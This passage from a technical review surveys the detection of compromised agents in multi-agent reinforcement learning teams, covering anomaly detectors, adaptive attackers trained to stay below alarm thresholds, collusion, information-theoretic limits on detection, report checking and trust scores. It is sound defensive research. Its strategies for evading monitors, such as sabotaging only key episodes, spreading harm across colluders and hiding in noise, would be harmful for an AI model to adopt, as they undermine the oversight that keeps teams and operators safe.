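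Defences for single agents face the same problem. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) first tested its defence on attackers unaware of it, then on attackers that targeted the defence and the agent's policy together. In the worst case, the informed attack lowered a simulated walking robot's performance by 28%. In some other tests the reward rose, so an attacker with more information does not always do more harm.

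### Staying normal on average

In 2023, Kazari and colleagues tested their discrete-action detector against an attacker with full knowledge of it. This attacker controls one agent, $v$, and knows every observer's predictions and threshold. They call its policy *expectedly undetectable* if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[c_t^{iv}\right] \ge \beta^{iv} \quad \text{for every observer } i \ne v \text{ and every step } t.$$

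Here $c_t^{iv}$ is observer $i$'s windowed normality score for agent $v$, and $\beta^{iv}$ is that observer's alarm threshold. The worst-case policy harms the team's long-term reward the most while meeting this condition.

The condition restricts the average score over many episodes, but an alarm depends on what happens in one. Suppose the attacker in the example retreats a quarter of the time and advances otherwise. Its average score is −0.97, so it is expectedly undetectable at a threshold of −1. But with a ten-step window, three retreats trigger an alarm, and any full window has a 47% chance of containing at least three. In a long battle, the observers would almost certainly catch this agent.

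An attacker can also break the condition but rarely be caught. If it scores −0.95 in nine episodes out of ten and −1.79 in the tenth, its average of −1.03 breaks the condition, but the observers catch it in only one episode in ten. Being expectedly undetectable is therefore not the same as having a low detection rate, and a limit on the harm from expectedly undetectable policies does not cover an attacker that accepts some risk of discovery.

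### The bound on harm

Finding the worst expectedly undetectable policy is intractable, because the condition must hold at every step and each windowed score depends on earlier steps. Kazari and colleagues therefore relax it. They require only that the discounted average of the single-step scores stays above the threshold for each observer:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1} z_t^{iv}\right] \ge \beta^{iv}.$$

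Every expectedly undetectable policy also meets this weaker condition. With a ten-step window, for example, the first 25 steps consist of an opening stretch of five steps and two full windows. The expected average of each part is at least $\beta^{iv}$, so the expected average of all 25 steps is too. The same argument works for any number of steps. The discounted average is a weighted average of these running averages, so it is also at least $\beta^{iv}$ in expectation.

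The relaxed problem thus allows the attacker every expectedly undetectable policy and some others, so its maximum harm is at least as large as that of any expectedly undetectable policy. Kazari and colleagues conclude that a defender who solves the relaxed problem has an upper bound on the harm an expectedly undetectable attack can do.

This reasoning is correct, and the bound can err only by overestimating the damage an expectedly undetectable attacker could do. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent could behave honestly for 83 steps and then retreat forever without violating the relaxed condition, but the ten-step detector would notice the change after about five retreats.

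The bound is hard to compute because it requires the best possible solution to the relaxed problem. Defenders look for that solution by training an attacker with reinforcement learning, but training may stop at a suboptimal policy. Suppose the maximum harm in the relaxed problem is 12, the worst expectedly undetectable policy causes 10, and the trained attacker causes 7. A defender who took 7 as the upper limit would underestimate the danger.

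Kazari and colleagues acknowledge that their method reaches the optimum only if the learning algorithm finds good solutions along the way. They trained several attackers, each with a different fixed weight on stealth, for 20,000 episodes and did not solve the problem for a particular threshold. A better-trained attacker might do more harm than these did.

A defender can avoid this dependence on training if the task is simple enough to analyse. *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) defines stealth by the expected number of extra alarms instead of the expected score, and bounds the damage with a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve exactly. The robots in the paper survey a grid and can remeasure a cell to check a teammate's report, so the attacker's choices are far easier to describe than those of a StarCraft unit.

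### Harm and detectability in the 2023 tests

Kazari and colleagues compared attackers by plotting the team's success against the share of attacks that the observers detected at a fixed false positive rate. They scaled success so that 1 was the level with no attack and 0 was the level under pure sabotage.

On the StarCraft maps and in Tag, attackers could avoid detection only by doing less damage. Mild caution barely helped on MMM, where the observers still caught the attacker in fewer than ten steps on average, with a false positive rate close to zero. More cautious attackers were harder to detect, but they behaved more like the honest agent they had replaced, and the team succeeded more often.

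Pure sabotage on MMM took longer to detect when it began partway through the battle, but a more cautious attacker was easier to catch when it started late. The cautious attacker's normality score barely dropped when its attack began, and normality scores are highest at the start of a battle.

The exception was Level-Based Foraging, where one attacker did as much harm as pure sabotage while the observers detected only about 20% of its attacks. The detector had an AUC of 0.979 against pure sabotage in the same task, so a defender who had tested only the fixed attacker would have thought the team well protected.

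Kazari and colleagues offer two explanations: the agents' observations have limited overlap, and the task may require such precise cooperation that a small change in one agent's policy ruins the result. If two robots must lift a crate at the same moment, for example, one that is always a step late can prevent every lift while doing almost everything else normally.

The experiment does not separate the two explanations. The high AUC against pure sabotage means that observers could recognise at least some harmful behaviour, which slightly favours the explanation based on precise cooperation. A direct test would be to repeat the attack with observers that can see the whole grid. If they still missed about 80% of the attacks, limited observations could not be the main reason.

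Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, measured how attackers affected an ordinary team in a larger Foraging task. On a scale where 1 is the best reward, the team scored 0.97 without an attack and 0.24 under either pure sabotage or an attacker trained to look normal. Training the attacker to put more weight on looking normal raised the team's score only to 0.35. On the StarCraft map 2s3z, the ordinary team won none of its battles against pure sabotage, 10% against the attacker trained to look normal and 38% against the one trained to put more weight on looking normal. These tests did not measure detection, but they again suggest that stealth reduces an attacker's damage less in Foraging than in StarCraft.

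Kazari and Dán also prove a version of the trade-off. When every agent can see the full state, a policy that lowers the team's expected return must assign different action probabilities from the honest policy, and the minimum difference grows with the square of the harm. The bound still allows moderate harm with a small difference, since halving the harm cuts the required difference to a quarter. The result does not directly cover an observer with a limited view, which may miss a difference that is visible in the full state.

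### Damage and detection with continuous actions

Kazari and colleagues tested their Gaussian detector in a similar way in 2025. The attacker could see the normality scores that the observers gave it, and its training penalised scores above or below the honest average. They trained two such attackers for each task, one with more weight on stealth.

Their paper lists the team's average reward under every attack, so we can compare the damage with the detection results. In Pistonball, the reward was 228.6 without an attack and 83.1 under pure sabotage, a loss of 145.5. The more cautious adaptive attacker lowered it to 139.3, a loss of 89.3, or 61% of the loss from pure sabotage. The table gives this percentage for each attack, followed by the Gaussian detector's AUC. Pure sabotage counts as 100% and had an AUC of at least 0.993 in every task.

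| Task | Adaptive, less cautious | Adaptive, more cautious | Random actions | Small nudges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | 89% / 0.929 | 81% / 0.954 | 66% / 0.995 | 32% / 0.674 |
| Tag | 99% / 0.988 | 88% / 0.968 | 91% / 0.843 | 31% / 0.653 |
| World Comm | 90% / 0.992 | 69% / 0.912 | 66% / 0.677 | 27% / 0.884 |
| Pistonball | 91% / 0.907 | 61% / 0.876 | 18% / 0.997 | 9% / 0.581 |

The Gaussian detector identified the adaptive attackers fairly well. Its AUC stayed above 0.87 in all eight tests. Counting only the attacks it caught, it took about as long to detect these attackers as to detect pure sabotage in most tasks. The older discrete detector had a lower AUC in every test, between 0.658 and 0.964, even though the attackers had trained to evade the Gaussian detector.

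Still, the more cautious Pistonball attacker did well over half of the worst attack's damage, and the detector's AUC against it was 0.876. The AUC alone leaves the practical risk uncertain, because a detector with that AUC could catch 75% of attacks with no false alarms, or catch none until it also flags 12% of honest episodes. A team that can tolerate only rare false alarms would be much safer with the first detector.

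Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with "very limited impact" can remain even partly undetected. The small nudges in Pistonball support this conclusion, since they were hard to detect and did 9% of the worst damage. The random actions in World Comm don't support it, because they had the lowest AUC of any attack that did more than a third of the worst damage. Kazari and colleagues call the resulting loss of reward negligible, but the reward fell by 19%, from 37.6 to 30.4. Sabotaging one agent has a limited effect in this task, since even pure sabotage lowered the reward by only 29%, and random actions achieved about two-thirds of that reduction.

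The same column gives a more serious reason to doubt the adaptive attackers. In Tag, random actions did slightly more damage than the more cautious adaptive attacker and were much harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.843 against 0.968. In World Comm, they did almost the same damage, with an AUC of 0.677 against 0.912. The differences in damage are small enough to be chance, but the differences in AUC are large. An attacker that knows the detector could have acted at random, so the trained attackers missed a better option in Tag and probably in World Comm, at least as measured by AUC, which averages over all false positive rates.

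This also weakens the 2023 paper's argument that a detector able to withstand an attacker with perfect knowledge should withstand one that knows less. The argument is sound if the informed attacker makes the best use of its knowledge, but here an attacker that knew nothing about the detector evaded it more successfully than the informed one did.

One possible cause is that the attacker's training penalised each score's distance from the honest average, whereas CUSUM raises an alarm when deviations accumulate. In Multiwalker, the more cautious attacker was easier to detect with CUSUM than the less cautious one. When Kazari and colleagues replaced CUSUM with the older window average, the less cautious attacker was easier to detect, with an AUC of 0.96 against 0.89 for the more cautious one. An attacker trained directly against CUSUM's alarms might be harder to detect than either, but the 2025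 results do not show by how much.

In other respects the tests favoured the attackers. Each attacker trained for 20,000 episodes against a team and a detector that never changed, and it could see the scores it was trying to keep normal. An attacker who takes over one robot in the field might have neither the scores nor an accurate simulator. The detector's AUC may therefore be lower than reported against the best possible attacker and higher against a typical one.

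### Defenders that respond and attackers that cooperate

Several detectors from 2026 have been tested only against attackers that do not take the detector into account. The four attacks in *BARD-MARL* follow fixed rules, including the one in which several traffic signals coordinate. Yu and colleagues leave for future work attackers that deliberately minimise their drift from normal behaviour.

*Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an adaptive test. Its compromised robots report objects that do not exist and leave out real ones, and several robots may back the same false report. In an "optimized" version of the attack, they check which neighbours can see the spot in question and what those neighbours reported one step earlier, then pick the lies the neighbours are least likely to contradict, up to a fixed number per step. The defence still identified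 the honest robots with 98.8% precision and 93.8% recall. But the attackers chose their lies by a formula that took no account of the learned trust model, so they did not try to exploit its mistakes.

In the 2023 and 2025 tests, Kazari and colleagues trained the team, then the detector, and finally the attacker before measuring the result. A real defender could then retrain the detector, and the attacker could retrain in response. The published results do not show who would gain from further rounds of retraining.

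Researchers in neighbouring fields have begun to train attackers and detectors against each other. For power grids, *Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Proactive False Data Injection Detection* (Chen, Nguyen and Hassanaly, 2024) proposes training one agent to find ways to falsify data while another learns to detect and locate the attacks. *Adapting Under Fire* (Rivas, Saika and colleagues, 2025) lets an attacker that alters network traffic and an intrusion detector adapt to each other. The detector's accuracy rose by 30% after two or three rounds of adaptation, each with only 25 to 30 samples. However, a network defender can collect labelled examples of malicious traffic, while a robot team may have no confirmed examples of sabotage by a teammate.

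Kazari and Dán retrained the team instead of the detector, exposing it to attackers of varying severity, and then tested it on attackers it had not trained against. The retrained team won 72% of its 2s3z battles against pure sabotage, while the ordinary team had won none. It won only 52% against the attacker trained to look normal and 71% against the more cautious version. In three of the four tasks, the less cautious stealthy attacker hurt the retrained team more than pure sabotage did. The retrained team adapts to what it infers about its teammates, so an attacker that looks nearly normal may give it less to react to.

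Kazari and Dán also trained a team against four fixed attackers with different balances of harm and stealth. On 2s3z, this team won only 14% of its battles against a stealthy attacker it had not trained against, while the team trained against attackers of varying severity won 52%. A detector retrained on a few known attackers might also do poorly against a new one, though this experiment measured victories, not detection.

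Collusion is another gap. The 2025 test with two compromised agents used only pure sabotage and random actions, and neither agent tried to avoid detection. *CAMA* (Niu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) notes that research on attacks has mainly considered single adversaries, and it studies groups of malicious agents that work together. Such agents could divide the harm so that each deviates only a little. The detectors judge each teammate separately, so they would not add these deviations together.

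In both of Kazari and colleagues' detectors, an alarm from any one observer counts as a detection. A compromised agent is also an observer, so it could falsely accuse an honest teammate. Their 2025 paper mentions requiring alarms from several observers, but the experiments use the single-alarm rule. Requiring two alarms would stop one false accuser but not a colluding pair, and it would make a real attack harder to confirm when only one honest agent can see it.

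Finally, the tested attackers kept the same policy in every episode. An attacker could behave honestly in most episodes and sabotage only the most important ones. In the example with a threshold of −1, an agent could retreat constantly in 43% of episodes and act honestly in the rest. Its average score would be −0.99, just above the threshold, so it would be expectedly undetectable even though the observers would catch it in every sabotaged episode. Both detectors reset their scores each episode, so earlier alarms would not count against the agent unless the team recorded them separately.

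## What no detector can see, and what checking adds

Retraining a detector can fix some of the weaknesses that an adaptive attacker finds, but every detector is limited by what its observers can see. If a compromised agent produces the same distribution of observations as an honest one, any test raises alarms equally often for both, so it does no better than chance.

### The largest possible gap

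Let $P$ be the distribution of everything the observers see in an episode when a teammate is honest, and $Q$ the distribution when it is compromised. Any detector, however complicated, divides the possible observations into those that raise an alarm and those that don't. If $A$ is the set that raises an alarm, the false positive rate is $P(A)$ and the true positive rate is $Q(A)$. The difference between them can never exceed the *total variation distance* between the two distributions:

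$$Q(A) - P(A) \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |Q(x)-P(x)|.$$

If the honest teammate attacks, advances and retreats with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a compromised one does so with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.2. An observer that sees a single action can raise an alarm when it is a retreat, which gives a true positive rate of 0.3 and a false positive rate of 0.1. The gap of 0.2 between these rates is the largest any rule can achieve.

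For long episodes this distance is hard to compute. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$, is easier to work with because the contributions of independent steps add up. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and Pinsker's inequality connects it to the gap:

$$\text{true positive rate} - \text{false positive rate} \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)/2}.$$

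Suppose a compromised teammate retreats in about 11.3% of steps, where an honest one retreats in 10%, and attacks correspondingly less often. Its behaviour then diverges from the honest teammate's by 0.001 nats per step, or 0.1 nats over 100 independent steps. The detection rate can therefore exceed the false positive rate by at most $\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 0.22, so a detector with a 5% false positive rate could catch at most 27% of compromised teammates. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) uses a related inequality that restricts the two error rates jointly, which lowers the maximum in this example to about 21%.

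A real detector will do even worse than these figures. The best possible test compares how likely the observations are under $P$ and under $Q$, but an observer has only an estimate of $P$ and usually knows nothing about $Q$.

### When longer observation helps

Small differences add up over time. The table continues the example of 0.001 nats per step. The last column uses a normal approximation for a test that knows both distributions.

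| Steps observed | KL divergence (nats) | Upper limit on the gap | Gap of the best test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 10 | no limit below 1 | 0.97 |

In the long run, detection errors shrink exponentially, and the fastest achievable rate is the KL divergence per step. *Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks* (2020) therefore uses this divergence to measure how stealthy an attack is.

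Observing a longer episode doesn't help detection if the harm depends on a single action. Suppose a robot has to open a gate at one moment in a 100-step episode. An honest robot misses the moment in 10% of episodes and a compromised one in 40%, and they behave identically in the other 99 steps. The gap between a detector's detection rate and its false-alarm rate then cannot exceed 0.3, and adding more identical steps would not raise that limit. If the compromised robot missed the moment every time, the gap could reach 0.9, but the alarm would come after the failure. Records from many episodes would reveal the difference, provided the team can tolerate that many failures. A few decisive moments may also explain the exception in Level-Based Foraging, where an attacker did full damage and mostly escaped detection.

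More data may also be useless when the attacker can tamper with the honest agent's record. *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (Tondi, Merhav and Barni, 2018) studies attackers who alter observations both to hide real attacks and to cause false alarms. Suppose an honest agent retreats in 10 of every 100 steps and a saboteur in 30. An attacker who can change 10 entries in every 100 can make both records show 20 retreats, and a detector that counts retreats will never separate them. The paper shows which pairs of sources become inseparable in this way at a given level of distortion, for detectors that use only how often each symbol occurs.

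### Harm outside the observers' view

A compromised teammate could retreat as often as an honest one but at the wrong moments. An observer that can see neither the enemies nor the consequences would see the same distribution from either teammate.

Franzmeyer and colleagues give a minimal example of such an attack on an agent's observations. The world starts in one of two states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and the agent must choose the action that suits the state. An attacker who always shows it the wrong state lowers its expected reward from 1 to 0. But the agent then sees the first state two thirds of the time instead of one third, which is detectable over repeated episodes. If the attacker always misreports the first state but misreports the second only half the time, the agent sees the first state in 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of episodes, the same as without an attack. The KL divergence is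 zero, yet the expected reward falls to 1/6.

This works because the agent does not observe its reward. If a team's return always lies between 0 and 20 and an attack lowers the average by 5, the distribution of returns must change by at least 5/20 = 0.25 in total variation. Observers who learn the return after each episode could therefore achieve a gap of at least 0.25 using the return alone, but too late for that episode.

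### Undetectable and unidentifiable attacks

Control engineers derived exact conditions for undetectability while studying power grids and water networks. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, model the plant as a linear system with known equations. The attackers know its full state and can add any signal to the components or measurements they control. Write $y(x, u_K, t)$ for the measurements at time $t$ when the system starts in state $x$ and a set $K$ of compromised components injects the signals $u_K$. The attack is *undetectable* if some attack-free run would have produced the same measurements throughout:

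$$y(x_1, u_K, t) = y(x_2, 0, t) \quad \text{for all } t.$$

It is *unidentifiable* if a different set $R$ of components, no larger than $K$, could have produced them:

$$y(x_1, u_K, t) = y(x_2, u_R, t) \quad \text{for all } t.$$

Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that $k$ components can mount an unidentifiable attack exactly when some set of at most $2k$ components can mount an undetectable one. The proof uses the linearity of the system. If attacks by two different sets of $k$ components produce the same measurements, subtracting one attack from the other gives an attack by at most $2k$ components with no visible effect.

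Three thermometers in one room illustrate the theorem. An attack is undetectable only if it shifts all three readings by the same amount. If one compromised thermometer reads 25° and the other two read 20°, it can be identified, because twice the number of compromised thermometers is less than the three needed for an undetectable attack. If two are compromised and both read 25°, the readings are the same as they would be if only the third were faulty. With only two thermometers, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which thermometer is faulty.

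*Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks* (2010) contains a similar result for agents that repeatedly average their values with their neighbours'. Honest agents can identify $k$ malicious agents only if the network is $(2k+1)$-connected, meaning that it stays connected after any $2k$ agents are removed. Robots that communicate along a line do not meet this condition even for one malicious agent.

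Pasqualetti and colleagues also compare three kinds of monitor. A static monitor checks each moment's measurements separately and cannot detect any attack that changes only the system's state. A dynamic monitor also uses the equations for how the state evolves, so it can detect many of these attacks. An active monitor injects test signals as well, but in the worst case it detects no more than a dynamic monitor, because in a linear system the response to the test adds to the effect of the attack. Test signals can still expose weaker attacks, such as replaying old measurements. A team of learned policies is not linear, so the theorem does not rule out that testing a suspicious teammate could help.

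All of this assumes measurements without noise. In *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017) add random noise, which can hide an attack, and let the defender use any detector. They call an attack strictly stealthy if no detector ever has a true positive rate above its false alarm rate, and show that this happens exactly when the KL divergence is zero at all times. An attack is $\epsilon$-stealthy if no detector can keep its miss rate below a fixed level while its false alarm rate falls faster than $e^{-\epsilon k}$ over $k$ steps. To be $\epsilon$-stealthy, an attack must keep the divergence to at most $\epsilon$ nats per step in the long run.

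They then derive the largest increase in the controller's estimation error that an $\epsilon$-stealthy attacker can cause. With one sensor and $\epsilon$ = 0.001 nats per step, the increase is about 6.5% of the normal variance of the controller's prediction error. At 0.1 nats per step, it is about 77%. In this range, cutting the attacker's stealth budget by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the maximum damage only by a factor of about 12.

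Bai and colleagues find that the attacker can do no damage at zero divergence, whereas the undetectable attack in Franzmeyer and colleagues' two-state example cut the reward by five sixths. The results differ because of what the defender can see. Bai and colleagues assume a system without the hidden internal motions that make undetectable attacks possible in the noiseless case, so any lasting manipulation eventually affects the sensors. In the two-state example, the attacker controls the only view of the state. A robot team whose members see different parts of the field is closer to that example, unless their views overlap enough to expose a false report.

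### How soon an alarm can come

A team in the field has to decide at every step whether to raise an alarm or keep watching. *Quickest detection* is the theory of raising it as soon as possible after behaviour changes, while limiting how often false alarms occur. If successive observations are independent and the average time between false alarms is $\gamma$ steps, the best achievable delay for large $\gamma$ is approximately

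$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log \gamma}{\text{KL divergence per step}}.$$

With one false alarm per 10,000 steps, an attack that differs from honest behaviour by 0.1 nats per step takes about 92 steps to detect. At 0.001 nats per step, it takes about 9,200. Making false alarms ten times rarer has a much smaller effect, adding 23 steps to the 92-step delay.

Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán (2025), in *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria*, apply this to repeated games in which a mediator recommends an action to each player, as a navigation service recommends routes to drivers. The attacker compromises the mediator rather than a player, and one victim monitors its own payoffs to detect the attack. The victim does not know how strong the attack is, so it uses a generalised form of CUSUM that tests for a range of strengths at once.

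In a two-player game, the victim normally earned 6.08 per round, and the attack reduced this by 0.5. With the detector set to one false alarm per 50,000 rounds, detection took about 500 rounds on average, and the victim lost less than 250 in total. The formula gives about 600 rounds, so it is a useful guide even though it is exact only in the limit. The detector also worked in a simulated traffic network with 528 players, where the recommendations only approximated an equilibrium.

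A milder attack can do more total damage because it takes longer to detect. For small losses, halving the loss per round cuts the KL divergence to about a quarter, which quadruples the detection delay and doubles the total loss before detection. Kazari and colleagues therefore tie the detector's settings to the length of the game. Over 500 rounds, an attack that reduces reward by less than 0.5 per round removes less than 250, or about 8% of the victim's expected total, even if the victim never detects it.

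Their guarantee for the defender covers only attacks that lower the victim's payoff as much as possible for a given KL divergence. An attacker who knows the detector might do more harm with a different kind of attack, although the detector also caught the randomly chosen attacks they tested. The theory also assumes that the mediator draws its recommendations independently each round. They describe the work as a first step towards teams trained by reinforcement learning, for which no comparable analysis exists.

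CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm if the team runs for long enough. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* uses a test that can limit the chance of ever raising one. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that everyone is playing as expected. If they are, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The monitor can therefore check the evidence after every round, and the number of rounds doesn't have to be fixed in advance.

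### Checking a report against the world

The limits so far apply to observers that only watch. A robot that visits a location to check a teammate's report makes a new observation, which can distinguish cases that looked identical before.

Anand and Pappas study this in their survey task, where robots measure the cells of a grid and share a map. The true values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 4. A false report about a cell that no other robot has visited can have the same distribution as a true one, so its KL divergence from honest behaviour can be zero. If another robot measures the same cell, the difference between the two values is normally distributed around 0 when the report is honest and around the size of the error when it is false. For a report that is off by 20, a single check contributes 6.25 nats, as much as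 6,250 steps of the subtle misbehaviour in the earlier example.

Anand and Pappas set their alarm at a difference of about 11, which 5% of honest pairs exceed. A check of the report that is off by 20 triggers the alarm 94% of the time, so catching that report depends mostly on whether the robots check it. If they check it with probability $q$, regardless of its value, no detector's detection rate for that report can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than $q$.

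This *verification probability* $q$ depends on the communication network and on how many measurements the robots can spare. Each neighbour of the watched robot keeps a pool of reports that only one robot has measured so far, and picks one at random for each check. If neighbour $j$ makes at least $s_j$ checks while the report is in its pool, and the pool never holds more than $E_j$ reports, then

$$q \;\ge\; 1 - \prod_{j}\left(1-\frac{1}{E_j}\right)^{s_j}.$$

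If two neighbours each make three checks from pools of five reports, each check misses a particular report with probability 0.8. All six miss it with probability $0.8^6$, or about 0.26, so the verification probability is at least 0.74. A third such neighbour would raise this bound to 0.87. With two neighbours and pools of ten reports, it would fall to 0.47. More links to the watched robot therefore help, but more links among the other robots can hurt because they add reports to the neighbours' pools.

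### From checks to a limit on damage

A false report usually causes an alarm if a robot checks it, and otherwise stays in the map. When the robots check a fraction $q$ of reports, an average of $(1-q)/q$ false reports go unnoticed for each one they catch. If the attacker must keep the number of extra alarms below some limit, the undetected damage it can do is therefore roughly proportional to $(1-q)/q$. This ratio is 1.86 at $q = 35\%$, 0.39 at 72% and 0.11 at 90%, so going from 35% to 72% cuts the possible damage by a factor of nearly five.

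In Anand and Pappas's setting, the ratio describes the worst case only up to a verification probability of about 0.89. Above that, small errors hidden in the measurement noise become the greater danger. Their bound also separately adds about 6.6 points for every cell that the compromised robot measures after an honest robot. By then it has seen the honest robot's value, so its agreement is not an independent check.

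A good average is not enough, because the worst attack concentrates on the reports least likely to face a check. Reports made near the end of the mission are a particular problem, since the neighbours may have spent their budgets by then and the verification probability drops to zero. Anand and Pappas propose a deadline after which the team accepts no new reports, with some checks held in reserve until then. If neighbour $j$ reserves $R_j$ checks, every report reaches a verification probability of at least $q_{\min}$ whenever

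$$\sum_j \frac{R_j}{E_j} \;\ge\; \log\frac{1}{1-q_{\min}}.$$

With pools of five, a target of 0.5 takes four reserved checks in total, and a target of 0.9 takes twelve. If the compromised robot can still make $n$ reports after its neighbours have used up the rest of their budgets, any schedule needs at least $q_{\min}n$ reserved checks to reach the target for all of those reports. The experiments did not use a deadline, so only the proof supports this rule.

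### Experiments with robot teams

In the main experiments, four simulated robots surveyed a 6-by-6 grid, with ten episodes per setting. Each robot could make 14 measurements, five more than the nine per robot needed to cover the grid. One team followed a script that used all five extra measurements for random checks. The other used a language model, Qwen3-8B, which was told that a teammate might be compromised but not how much to check.

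To measure verification, Anand and Pappas kept all the robots honest and tracked the reports of the one with the fewest links. The scripted robots verified 35% of its reports, against a lower bound of 19%. The language-model robots verified 72%, against a bound of 41%. Both results support the bound, but Anand and Pappas calculated it from the number of checks and the pool sizes in the finished episodes. The results therefore confirm the step from checks to verification, but don't show that a designer can predict $q$ before the mission.

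That prediction would be difficult for the language-model team, because its robots made between 1 and 13 checks per episode under the same instructions in the later experiments with an attacker. On average, a robot used 8.2 of its 14 measurements on checks, which left fewer than six for new cells, so on average these teams cannot have covered the grid. The damage bound doesn't include the missing cells, because it counts only errors in the map.

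More links helped up to a point. In teams of six, the scripted robots verified 37% of the watched robot's reports when it had one neighbour and 89% when it had four. The language-model robots verified 84% when it had three neighbours but only 72% when it had four, and the lower bound also fell.

Anand and Pappas then added a scripted attacker built from their analysis, with a budget for the number of extra alarms it could cause. The table gives the total error it added to the map, followed by the theoretical limit. Against the language-model team, the attacker caused more alarms than planned, partly because two robots sometimes checked the same false report, so the limits for that team use the actual number.

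| Planned extra alarms | Scripted team: damage / limit | Language-model team: actual extra alarms | Language-model team: damage / limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 63 / 84 | 0.43 | 20 / 31 |
| 0.5 | 86 / 122 | 0.83 | 59 / 55 |
| 1 | 118 / 216 | 1.37 | 65 / 118 |
| 2 | 278 / 582 | 3.83 | 99 / 279 |

The team that checked more suffered 31% to 68% less damage at the same planned budget. Damage exceeded the bound once, by 4 points with a standard error of 16, which is well within chance. Ten episodes per setting are too few to rule out a small violation of the bound, but the results are consistent with its main prediction about the value of checking.

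A language model acting as the attacker exceeded its alarm budget, although its instructions included the budget and a running count of the alarms. It caused 10 to 12 extra alarms per episode whatever the limit, and did roughly as much damage as the scripted attacker did with about one extra alarm. Any defender who counted alarms would have noticed it. This is weak evidence that language-model attackers in general are easy to notice, because the experiment used a single small model and a more capable one might stay within the budget.

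Many of the scripted attacker's false values were conspicuous, but the honest language-model robots checked 68% of the attacker's false reports and 62% of its honest ones, a difference within the margin of error. Checking suspicious values first might catch more errors, but the guarantees would need a new proof because they assume that a report's value does not affect its chance of being checked.

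They also assume that each robot sends the same map to all its neighbours, that the cells do not change, and that at most one other robot measures each cell the compromised robot reports. A report of a moving enemy would be much harder to check, since the enemy may have left before a teammate arrives.

The most important restriction is that exactly one robot is compromised. In the example with two neighbours, a second traitor would leave only three honest checks, which lowers the bound from 0.74 to 0.49. Even that figure could be too high, because the second traitor could confirm a false report, which would remove it from the pool before an honest robot picks it.

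Finally, the robots keep a trust value for each neighbour but never act on it. A robot that has given several false reports still contributes to the map on the same terms as its teammates, and its next report is no more likely to be checked.

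## Trust and belief: estimating who is reliable

A normality score measures only how well a teammate's actions fit a prediction, and honest agents need to know more than that to act on what they have seen. A *trust value* is a running estimate of how reliable the teammate is for some purpose, such as carrying crates or reporting positions. A *posterior belief* is the probability that the teammate is compromised, updated by Bayes' rule.

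A teammate's normality score, its trust value and the belief that it is compromised can support different conclusions about it. Suppose a robot drops four crates in ten, as it always has, because its gripper is small. It behaves as predicted and shows no sign of an attack, so its normality score is high and the belief that it is compromised stays low, but its trust value for carrying crates should be only about 0.6. A competent replacement with unfamiliar habits may look abnormal but deserve full trust.

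A posterior belief also requires an assumption about how compromised agents behave. If an honest agent takes action $a$ with probability $p(a)$ and a compromised one with probability $q(a)$, each observed action changes the belief $b$ as follows:

$$\frac{b_{\text{new}}}{1-b_{\text{new}}} = \frac{b_{\text{old}}}{1-b_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{q(a)}{p(a)}.$$

The teammate in the earlier example attacks, advances and retreats with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 when honest, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 when compromised. If the observer starts with a belief of 0.1 that the teammate is compromised, one retreat raises it to 0.25, a second to 0.5 and a third to 0.75. The same three retreats would give a low normality score, but the observer could not tell from that score alone whether the teammate is more likely to be compromised than honest.

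Some systems described as trust-based actually apply a threshold to an anomaly score. In *Trust-Based Information Filtering for Robust Decentralized Execution of Pre-Trained MARL Policies* (2025), Rudzītis and Chiumento added a filter of this kind to three simulated drones already trained to fly in a V formation. They recorded 100 episodes of normal flight, and each drone compared incoming messages with that record, for example by checking whether a reported position matched the previous position and velocity. It replaced abnormal-looking messages with an average of recent values or an extrapolation from the last two trusted values. The best set of features had an F1 score of 0.999. However, the filter evaluates each message separately, so a drone's earlier false messages don't reduce trust in its next one.

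### Counting good and bad acts

The simplest trust value that does remember comes from online commerce. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, count an agent's good acts $r$ and bad acts $s$ and estimate the chance that its next act will be good as

$$\text{trust} = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}.$$

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. If every value of the unknown chance is equally likely at first, then after $r$ good and $s$ bad acts the chance has a beta distribution with parameters $r+1$ and $s+1$. The mean of this distribution is the estimate above. An agent with no recorded acts has a trust value of 0.5, and one with seven good acts and one bad act has a trust value of 8/10 = 0.8.

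The beta distribution also shows how certain the estimate is. An agent with fifty good and fifty bad acts has a trust value of 0.5, the same as a stranger, but the standard deviation is 0.05 instead of the stranger's 0.29. An observer that keeps only the trust value cannot tell an unknown agent from one it knows to be unreliable half the time.

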